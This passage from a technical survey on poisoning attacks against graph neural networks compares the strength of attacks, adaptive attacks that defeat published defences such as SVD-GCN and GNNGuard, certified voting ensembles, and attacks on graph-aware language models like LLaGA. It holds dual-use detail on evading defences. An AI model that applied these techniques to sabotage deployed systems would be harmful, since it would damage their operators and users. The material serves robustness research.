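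| Metacon-D | 76.88% | 65.38% | 76.42% | 78.83% |
| MetaDist | 67.23% | 57.55% | 68.06% | 73.77% |

MetaDist is the strongest attack on every graph, by 1.6 to 6.0 points. The second strongest is GraD on Cora and Citeseer, Metacon-S on PolBlogs, and AtkSE on Cora-ML, so a tester without MetaDist would have to run several of the older attacks to find the worst case. PGD with a cross-entropy loss made the GCN a point more accurate on Cora, which shows that edges chosen for fixed weights can fail completely after retraining.

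The drops are much smaller for GAT, the graph attention network.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.35% | 73.25% | 95.40% | 85.55% |
| DICE | 83.27% | 72.33% | 90.58% | 84.07% |
| Meta-Self | 80.62% | 73.09% | 88.24% | 82.25% |
| AtkSE | 83.62% | 72.58% | 85.97% | 76.87% |
| GraD | 79.67% | 71.61% | 85.44% | 82.46% |
| Metacon-D | 79.62% | 67.88% | 84.83% | 80.95% |
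| MetaDist | 78.59% | 66.60% | 75.63% | 76.83% |

MetaDist lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 15.5 points and GAT's by 5.8. On Citeseer, GraD lowered the GCN's accuracy by 11.7 points and GAT's by 1.6, and Meta-Self harmed GAT less than random edge changes did. All the surrogates here were GCNs, so GAT may have lost less because it is more robust or because the edge changes were chosen to harm a GCN. Telling these explanations apart would require an attack that differentiates through GAT's own training.

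Metacon-D looks better in this table than in the last one. It lowered GAT's accuracy on Citeseer by 5.4 points, more than three times as much as GraD. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, it also lowered GAT's accuracy on Citeseer by 2.3 points more than Metattack did. Spreading changes beyond the labelled nodes may make an attack less dependent on the victim's architecture, though the same tests showed no such benefit on PolBlogs.

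MetaDist also did the most damage to the three defences Peng and Xu tried on Cora and PolBlogs. ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph, kept 94.3% accuracy on PolBlogs under Meta-Self but 85.6% under MetaDist. MetaDist chose its edges using an ordinary surrogate and did not target ProGNN, so even this attack is an easy test for the defence.

Researchers have been slow to test defences against the stronger attacks. *RGDM* uses Meta-Self as the most destructive version of Metattack, which is reasonable for the 2019 versions. In Peng and Xu's benchmark, however, a GCN was 7 to 11 points more accurate under Meta-Self than under MetaDist. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) extends the meta-gradient method to attack models that predict missing edges instead of node classes.

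### Why Meta-Self does less damage in the rerun

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self lowered the GCN's accuracy by 5.0 points in the 2026 benchmark, compared with 7.9 in 2019. Two studies published between those years found drops close to the 2019 figure or larger.

| Study | Clean accuracy | After Meta-Self | Drop in points | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann (2019) | 83.4% | 75.5% | 7.9 | Linear GCN |
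| GraD experiments (2023) | 84.0% | 76.2% | 7.8 | Linear GCN |
| Yoon and colleagues (2024) | 85.3% | 76.4% | 8.9 | Linear GCN |
| Peng and Xu (2026) | 85.6% | 80.6% | 5.0 | Standard two-layer GCN |

The choice of labelled nodes could account for the whole difference. Zügner and Günnemann report the error after the attack with a confidence interval of plus or minus one point over 50 runs. If that interval treats the runs as independent, single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Judging by Peng and Xu's results, little of that came from training the victim with different seeds, which moved their accuracy by only 0.3 points. Most of the variation in the 2019 results therefore probably came from the five splits and the attacks computed on them. Peng and Xu describe training each victim ten times but don't mention repeating the experiment over different splits, and on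 a single split a drop of 5.0 points would not be unusual.

The surrogate is the most visible difference in the table. A standard GCN resembles the victim more closely than a linear one, which should help the attack transfer to the victim. But its training loss, unlike the linear GCN's, is not convex, so the meta-gradient may be a less reliable guide. It is also unclear whether Meta-Self used this surrogate, because Peng and Xu write both that they gave the attacks a standard GCN and that they kept each attack's recommended settings.

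A better-trained victim is a weaker explanation. The GCN in the 2026 benchmark was about two points more accurate on the clean graph than the one in 2019, and Ngo and colleagues found that the victim's training can greatly change how strong an attack appears. But Yoon and colleagues' GCN was almost as accurate before the attack as the 2026 one, and it lost more accuracy than any other. Meta-Self was not weak throughout the 2026 benchmark either. It lowered accuracy on PolBlogs by 17.7 points, slightly more than in 2019.

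Exchanging the altered graphs would be the most direct way to settle the matter. If the 2019 graphs also lower the 2026 victim's accuracy by only five points, the cause is the victim's training. If they lower it by eight, the cause is the attack or the split. The answer matters for judging MetaDist on Cora-ML, where its lead over Meta-Self is 6.8 points but would be about four if Meta-Self had done as much damage as in 2019.

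## Judging a model from the result

If an attack brings a model down to 75% accuracy, another set of edges within the same budget might bring it down to 60%. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. A certificate, which is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated budget, gives a lower bound. The certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified, and the true worst case lies somewhere in between:

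$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \text{accuracy}(A')\ \le\ \text{accuracy after any one attack}$$

As before, $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce.

Most claims about robustness to poisoning rest on the right-hand side alone, and often on a loose version of it. A typical test trains a new defence on a graph that Metattack altered to damage a linear GCN, then measures the accuracy. This is a weak test because a defence that deletes edges between papers with few words in common, for example, will do well if Metattack happened to add many such edges. An attacker who knew about the deletions would have added different edges.

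### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the model and its defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences, sorted them into categories, and chose seven popular ones to cover the range before running any experiments. For the direct poisoning attacks, they unrolled the defence's own training instead of a linear GCN's. They had to change the attack because most defences have a component that blocks the gradient or makes it unstable.

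| Defence | How it works | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common | None, since the gradient is zero for deleted edges |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified (low-rank) version | Use a stable stand-in for the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up adjacency matrix along with its weights | Drop one term of the training loss and start from edges that damage a GCN |
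| GRAND | Trains on several randomly altered copies of the data | Use one copy per step with a fixed random seed, and start from edges that damage ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Let the gradient through for edges that the defence filters out |
| RGCN | Represents nodes by probability distributions and plays down uncertain features | Enlarge a tiny constant that makes the derivatives unstable |
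| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Compute distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge has a gradient |

These changes apply only while the attacker is searching for edges. The final test always trains the complete defence on the altered graph.

SVD-GCN shows how large the difference can be. It keeps the 50 strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, on the theory that an attacker's edges are noise that will disappear with the rest. Many edges chosen by Nettack do disappear. Differentiating through the simplification is not much help either, because a small change to the graph can change the patterns a great deal. But the strongest patterns are concentrated on a few nodes with many neighbours, so an edge between two such nodes survives. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave each possible edge a weight for how much of it would survive, and collected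 these weights in a matrix $W$. If $\mathrm{LR}$ is the simplification and $\delta A$ the attacker's changes, their stand-in is

$$\mathrm{LR}(A + \delta A)\ \approx\ \mathrm{LR}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The right-hand side has usable gradients. With a 2.5% poisoning budget on Cora-ML, about 127 edges in their version of the graph, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24%, far below that of a GCN with no defence at all.

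The defences based on similarity also failed. An attacker can get past Jaccard-GCN just by connecting papers that share some vocabulary. The edges that worked against it joined papers of the same class about as often as those that worked against a plain GCN, so sharing a few words is a poor sign that two papers share a topic. Against GNNGuard, the attack connected nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual.

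Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that whoever proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it. For the simpler defences, that effort is small. The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour to develop and the one on SVD-GCN took three days, while ProGNN required a collection of tricks.

### How Meta-PGD chooses its edges

Meta-PGD uses the same meta-gradient as Metattack but adjusts all possible changes together.

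1. Give every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of changing that pair.
2. Train the model on the graph with the fractional edges that these numbers describe. Differentiate back through the training to get the meta-gradient for every pair.
3. Move all the numbers a small step in the direction that raises the attacker's loss.
4. Project the numbers back to the budget. Clip them to the range from 0 to 1 and, if their sum is still too large, replace them with the closest set of numbers that fits.
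5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. At the end, draw 100 graphs from the probabilities, all within the budget, and keep the one with the highest loss.

The projection in step 4 reduces the candidates' numbers so that their sum fits the budget. Suppose four pairs have the numbers 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the budget is one edge. Their sum is 1.9, which is over the budget. To find the closest set of numbers that fits, the projection subtracts 0.267 from each and replaces any negative result with zero, which leaves 0.633, 0.333, 0.033 and 0. The weakest candidate drops out, but it can return in a later round if its gradient improves.

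This ability to change course is Meta-PGD's main advantage over a greedy attack, but it can still end up with a poor set of edges, depending on where it starts. In the one-weight model used earlier, a greedy attacker links the labelled node to two neighbours with feature −1 and reaches a loss of 1.125, although linking it to two neighbours with feature 2.5 would give 2.0. On the clean graph, the gradient for a neighbour with feature $x$ is $-0.25x$, so Meta-PGD would start in the same direction as the greedy attacker. If it started with the edges to both feature-2.5 neighbours, the weight would be 3 and the gradient would be $+x$, which favours keeping them. This may be why Mujkanovic and colleagues had to start some attacks from edges that had worked against another model. For GRAND, starting from an attack on a GCN was not enough, but starting from an attack on ProGNN was.

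Meta-PGD also has two drawbacks that Metattack avoids. One greedy Metattack run produces an attack for every smaller budget too, while Meta-PGD needs a new run for each budget. Meta-PGD also trains on fractional edges, and the whole edges it samples at the end may do less damage than the fractional ones. Overall, Mujkanovic and colleagues found Meta-PGD slightly more successful than Metattack for poisoning, but not against every defence, so they ran both.

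### The attacker's loss and optimiser

GraD's loss is one remedy for cross-entropy's waste of edge changes. An alternative is the logit margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is negative when the model is wrong, so the attacker tries to lower it. The plain margin has no lower limit, so it also wastes edge changes.

Mujkanovic and colleagues used two bounded versions of the classification margin. The tanh logit margin applies the function tanh to the margin, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The probability margin stays in the same range because it compares class probabilities instead of scores. Suppose there are two nodes and two classes, and one attack leaves the correct classes with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.60, while another leaves both at 0.30. By the average unbounded logit margin, the first attack does more damage, even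 though it misclassifies only one node and the second misclassifies both. By the average of either bounded margin, the second attack does more damage.

| | Probabilities 0.01 and 0.60 | Probabilities 0.30 and 0.30 | Attack the loss prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1 | 2 | – |
| Cross-entropy (higher is better for the attacker) | 5.12 | 2.41 | The one with 1 mistake |
| Logit margin (lower is better) | −4.19 | −1.69 | The one with 1 mistake |
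| Probability margin (lower is better) | −0.78 | −0.80 | The one with 2 mistakes |
| Tanh logit margin (lower is better) | −0.62 | −1.38 | The one with 2 mistakes |

With two classes, the probability margin is $2q-1$, where $q$ is the probability of the correct class. Minimising it is the same as maximising GraD's loss, $-q$, so the two repairs are equivalent in this case. In the experiments, the two limited margins performed better than the other losses in almost all cases.

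Metattack was nearly always weaker when the attacker trained the unrolled model with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients, than with ordinary gradient descent. Against a GCN, the better version used 100 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. This is a little surprising, because the victim GCN was trained with Adam, so the attacker did better by imitating it less closely. One possible reason is that Adam divides by quantities that can be very small, which makes derivatives through many steps unstable. A tester who uses Adam because the victim does could easily report a defence as robust when the attack was just badly set up.

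### From many attacks to one score

No single attack is strongest at every budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues combined them. For each budget, they took the lowest accuracy that any attack had reached at that budget or a smaller one, including attacks that reused edge changes found against other defences. The resulting curve never rises as the budget grows, and it gives the tightest upper bound on worst-case accuracy that these attacks together provide.

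To compare two curves, they measured the area between each curve and the accuracy of an MLP:

$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve meets the MLP's line. Beyond $b_0$, a defender would do better to ignore the graph and use the MLP, so the area excludes larger budgets. The scaled area is 0% for an MLP and 100% for a model that is always right.

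A GNN with a higher score can be less accurate at a given attack budget. Suppose an MLP has 70% accuracy. One GNN's accuracy falls linearly from 84% to 70% at a 5% budget, and another's falls linearly from 76% to 70% at a 10% budget. The areas between their curves and the MLP's accuracy are 35 and 30, so the first GNN scores higher. But at a 5% budget, the second GNN still has 73% accuracy, while the first is no better than the MLP. For a tester with a particular threat in mind, the curve is more useful than the score.

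The score also rewards accuracy on the clean graph, where each curve starts. This partly explains why Mujkanovic and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be more robust, whereas others have found the reverse for images.

### How the seven defences did

Adaptive attacks lowered the area score by 40% on average, compared with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN and transferred to the defence. This is a relative fall, not a drop of 40 points in accuracy. The average covers global and single-node attacks, in both poisoning and evasion settings, so it does not measure global poisoning alone. The fall was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The transferred attacks were a little stronger than usual, because for each global budthey were the best of several against the GCN.

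Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under the strongest global attacks, and most of the rest were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their inventors had reported. GRAND looked like a good choice on Citeseer but was less impressive on Cora-ML. The pattern was similar on ogbn-arxiv, a graph of about 170,000 papers. A filter like Jaccard-GCN's helped there against transferred edges, but in a single run under an adaptive attack, the filtered model did slightly worse than a GCN.

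The comparison probably makes the defences look stronger than they are. Several research groups have spent years developing attacks on GCNs, while each of these defences faced attacks designed by one group, so the upper bound for the GCN is probably tighter. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tuned both the defences and the GCN to resist their attacks wherever they could, after finding that many defences did poorly with their published settings. Tuning matters for label poisoning too. *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) found that attacks on training labels had looked stronger than they were, partly because earlier tests left the attacked models untuned.

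Transferred edges are still useful as a first check. Mujkanovic and colleagues tried the edges from each adaptive attack on every other model, for both poisoning and evasion. Edges made for ProGNN transferred particularly well, and the best pair of sources for poisoning was ProGNN and RGCN. They published the altered graphs so that anyone can quickly train a new defence on them. Failing on any of these graphs is enough to show that a defence is not robust, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is, because a model's own adaptive attack was the strongest in 15 of 16 comparisons. For example, SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test without the graphs made for it.

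### A vote that a few edges cannot change

Even stronger attacks cannot give a lower bound on a model's worst-case accuracy under poisoning. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained one in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* by training many models on separate parts of the graph and combining their predictions by vote.

The method divides the edges into $k$ parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a number that looks random. For each edge, it applies the function to the features of the two end nodes, once in each order, adds the results, and divides by $k$. The remainder is the number of the part that contains the edge. The method then trains one GNN per part, giving each model every node, all the features and all the known labels, but only the edges in its part.

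One changed edge can alter at most one vote. This rule assigns each edge to a part using only the features of the edge's two ends, which the attacker cannot change in this setting. Adding or deleting an edge therefore affects only one part. Training is deterministic, with fixed random seeds, so a model whose part is unchanged ends up with the same weights and casts the same vote.

Suppose nine models vote on a paper's topic, and six vote for learning theory, two for neural networks and one for genetic algorithms. At worst, one changed edge moves a vote from learning theory to neural networks, which makes it five to three and reduces the lead by two. A second change makes it four all, and a third makes it three to five. The prediction therefore survives one change for certain. Whether it survives two depends on the rule for ties, which favours the class with the lower number. In general, if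 $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the prediction is safe against

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb 1[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed edges, where the last term is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If learning theory wins ties, $r = (6-2)/2 = 2$. If it loses them, $r$ is 3/2 rounded down, or 1.

Gosch and colleagues used 800 parts for their main edge certificates. If the winning class also wins ties, the formula gives the following.

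| Votes for the winner | Votes for the runner-up | Changes the prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 100 |
| 700 | 100 | 300 |
| 799 | 1 | 399 |
| 800 | 0 | 400 |

No prediction can survive more than 400 changes, because an attacker who controls 401 of the 800 votes has a majority. A 5% attack on Cora-ML changes 399 edges, so 800 parts are just enough to protect against it, and only for papers where at most one model disagrees with the rest.

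### Why a sparse graph needs synthetic edges

Splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 parts leaves about ten edges in each, so nearly all of the 2,810 papers have no neighbours within a given part.

A larger graph does not help, because the vote needs at least $2fE$ parts to cover a fraction $f$ of a graph's $E$ edges. An average part therefore has at most $1/(2f)$ edges. That is ten edges for a 5% budget and only 50 for a 1% budget, whether the graph has 8,000 edges or 8 million.

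The plain version of the method fails long before this. On Cora-ML, its vote becomes less accurate than an MLP once there are more than about 30 parts. With 30 parts, it can certify at most 15 changes, or 0.2% of the edges.

An MLP doesn't use edges, so its accuracy on Cora-ML (74.0% in these experiments) holds against any number of edge changes. A certified accuracy below 74.0% on that dataset is therefore worthless. PGNNCert, an earlier certificate based on a similar division of the graph, had a certified accuracy below the MLP's accuracy on every dataset that Gosch and colleagues tried.

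They repair this by adding synthetic edges to each part. They train a first GNN on the part, rank pairs of nodes by how confidently it puts both in the same class, and add edges between the highest-ranked pairs. They then train a second GNN on the denser graph and use its prediction as the part's vote. They add up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph has. Each part's synthetic edges come only from its own model, because if all the parts shared a set of predictions, one changed edge could affect every vote and the proof would fail.

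With this repair, the vote reaches about 76% accuracy on the clean Cora-ML graph, about two points above the MLP but below the 78.8% of one GCN trained on all the edges. Certified accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so the certificate stops being useful once about 2% of the test papers have lost their guarantee. For it to be useful at 399 changes, the votes would have to be correct and almost unanimous on 74% of the test papers.

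These models may also make little use of the real graph. A first GNN with ten edges is almost an MLP, and it chooses the synthetic edges mostly from features and labels. The final ensemble may be robust largely for the same reason as an MLP, which ignores edges, with a small gain from averaging over papers that look alike. This would still be a good classifier, but it would not make full use of citations while staying safe from bad ones. APPNP, a GNN that spreads predictions over longer distances, reached 85.1% accuracy on the clean graph without any guarantee, so someone who would otherwise use APPNP gives up about nine points of accuracy for the certificate.

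Citeseer leaves even less reason to use a GCN. The MLP had 70.4% accuracy there and the GCN 67.5%, before any attack. PubMed has more room, with 73.1% for the MLP and 83.7% for the GCN, but a 5% budget is 2,216 edges, so 800 parts cover less than 1% of the graph. (These experiments used 30% of the nodes as labelled training nodes, three times as many as Zügner and Günnemann, so the accuracies don't carry over to the attacks described earlier.)

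Using more parts raises the limit, and the main drawback is the extra computing time. With one synthetic edge for each original edge, each part of Cora-ML took 1.9 seconds on an old graphics card, or about 25 minutes for all 800 parts. Each part of ogbn-arxiv took 68 seconds. Useful certificates usually need far more than one synthetic edge per original edge, so Gosch and colleagues consider the edge certificate impractical for graphs of this size. The method also relies on homophily, because the synthetic edges join papers that seem to share a class. On artificial graphs, it began to help at 60% homophily and worked well when homophily exceeded 70%.

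### The gap between the two bounds

The voting ensemble also has an upper bound, though a weak one. Gosch and colleagues ran Meta-PGD against a single GCN, put the resulting edges into the graph, trained the ensemble on it, and found that accuracy hardly changed.

This is unsurprising given the number of models affected. If an attacker chooses 399 edges without regard to the hash function, they will fall in only about 314 of the 800 parts, because some parts get two or more. The models for the other 486 parts are unaffected, and they are already a majority. An attacker who knew the hash function could pick edges from 399 different parts, since each part has nearly 5,000 pairs of nodes on average. But each edge would also have to change its model's vote on many papers at once. The certificate assumes that the attacker can always do this, and it treats each paper separately, as if the whole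 budget were available for every one. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore probably well above the certified accuracy.

Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute an adaptive attack on such an ensemble. This would require unrolling the training of hundreds of models, each on its own part of the graph, and Gosch and colleagues leave it as an open problem. The certificate also applies only to the ensemble. For a single GCN trained on the whole graph, which amounts to a vote with one voter, the formula gives zero.

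### Models that use language-model features

Researchers have also begun to replace the word counts in these graphs with text representations from language models. A GNN with better features should depend less on its edges, and so lose less accuracy when they are wrong. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 such models, combining eight sources of text features with three GNNs. They poisoned four graphs, with 10% of the nodes labelled, and repeated each experiment five times. Two of the graphs were samples, one from a network of Amazon products and one from Tape-arxiv23, a collection of computer science papers from 2023 or later.

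The table shows a GCN's accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the edges, with the relative drop from its clean accuracy in brackets. "Traditional" means word counts or similar features. TAPE uses explanations written by GPT-3.5. The other rows use the named language model to turn the text into numbers.

| Features | Cora | PubMed | Amazon products | Tape-arxiv23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 74.6% (7.9%) | 74.1% (14.0%) | 63.8% (3.3%) | 51.0% (11.6%) |
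| TAPE | 78.0% (4.6%) | 84.9% (8.8%) | 84.3% (1.8%) | 71.3% (4.2%) |
| E5-Large | 80.6% (4.5%) | 84.7% (9.0%) | 83.2% (2.0%) | 70.0% (4.2%) |
| LLaMA-2 | 77.4% (5.2%) | 73.1% (16.9%) | 81.8% (2.3%) | 64.8% (9.4%) |
| ModernBert | 72.4% (6.9%) | 83.6% (7.5%) | 82.1% (1.9%) | 66.3% (5.7%) |

On every graph, TAPE and E5-Large features gave higher accuracy than traditional features and lost a smaller share of clean accuracy. Language-model features did not always improve robustness, though. The GCN lost more accuracy on PubMed with LLaMA-2 features than with traditional ones, and it was less accurate on Cora with ModernBert features. The choice of GNN also mattered. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, had 93.9% accuracy on PubMed with E5-Large features and lost only 0.2% of its clean accuracy.

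Such a small loss suggests that the model hardly needs the edges. On PubMed, 93% of a paper's nearest neighbours by E5-Large features are in the same class, compared with 76% for traditional features. A classifier that used only the text might therefore do about as well as GraphSAGE did. Training an MLP on the same features would show whether it does, and any test of this kind should include one.

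Ma and colleagues also checked whether the language models had memorised the labels. They included test papers in the data used to adapt E5-Large, varying the proportion from 0% to 100%. Accuracy under attack rose with the proportion, but its relative fall stayed about the same, and the features still helped when there was no overlap. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from memorised labels.

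The attack was not adaptive. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker does not know the victim's model, so the edges were not tailored to any of these features. The attack also looks weak for the number of edges it changed. A GCN with traditional features lost 6.4 points on Cora, much less than in Zhan and Pei's experiments with the same share of edges, perhaps because the victim trained on labelled nodes the attacker had not planned for. An adaptive version would not be hard to build, because a language model turns the text into a feature matrix, and an attacker can give the surrogate the same matrix.

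An attacker can change the text as well as the edges. When Ma and colleagues also rewrote sentences in the training papers on PubMed, the GCN's accuracy with E5-Large features dropped from 84.7% to 77.1%. With traditional features, it dropped by less than a point, to 73.4%, so E5-Large lost most of its advantage.

### Language models that take a graph as input

In other systems, the language model itself makes the prediction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* tests two such systems, LLaGA and GraphPrompter. LLaGA lists a node's sampled neighbours in a fixed-length sequence and uses a small trained network, the projector, to translate the sequence into input for a language model. GraphPrompter encodes the graph with a GNN, translates the result with its own projector, and adds the node's text. Both freeze the language model's weights, so poisoning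 affects them mainly through the projector's training.

Metattack changed 10% of the edges, and 60% of the nodes were labelled. For the poisoning test, the experimenters retrained the projector on the altered graph.

| System and graph | Clean | After poisoning | After evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| LLaGA, Citeseer | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
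| GraphPrompter, Citeseer | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

LLaGA's accuracy on Cora is 35 points higher after poisoning than in the evasion test, although it makes its predictions on the same kind of altered graph in both. Retraining repaired most of the damage, even though Metattack picks its edges to make retraining harmful. The weight-swap test on a GCN showed the reverse, with the altered graph doing little harm as an input but great harm as training data. The likely reason is that Metattack's edges are chosen to disrupt the training of a linear GCN rather than a projector. The large share of labelled nodes may also help, since it gives the projector many more examples for learning to handle bad neighbours.

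These attacks were not adaptive either, since the attacker had no knowledge of the system. The study includes one attack designed around LLaGA, which pads a node's sequence when the node has too few neighbours. The attacker adds edges so that distant nodes with many links fill the padded places. When used for poisoning, the strongest version lowered accuracy to 0.82 on Cora, 0.62 on Citeseer and 0.81 on PubMed. It did much more harm on PubMed than Metattack, which had barely affected LLaGA there. A low-effort attack that exploits a model's design can therefore expose a weakness that a standard attack does not reveal.

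The same study proposes a defence, GaLGuard, which combines a filter for edges between dissimilar nodes, an adapted version of GNNGuard, and a language model that corrects suspicious text. Under Metattack poisoning, it raised GraphPrompter's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.68 on Citeseer and from 0.85 to 0.89 on PubMed. However, the attack's edges were not chosen to get past the filter, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had already shown that connecting nodes with similar features can get past GNNGuard. A proper test would have to unroll the projector's training with the filter in place. The projector is small, but every training step requires derivatives through a frozen language model with 7 billion weights.
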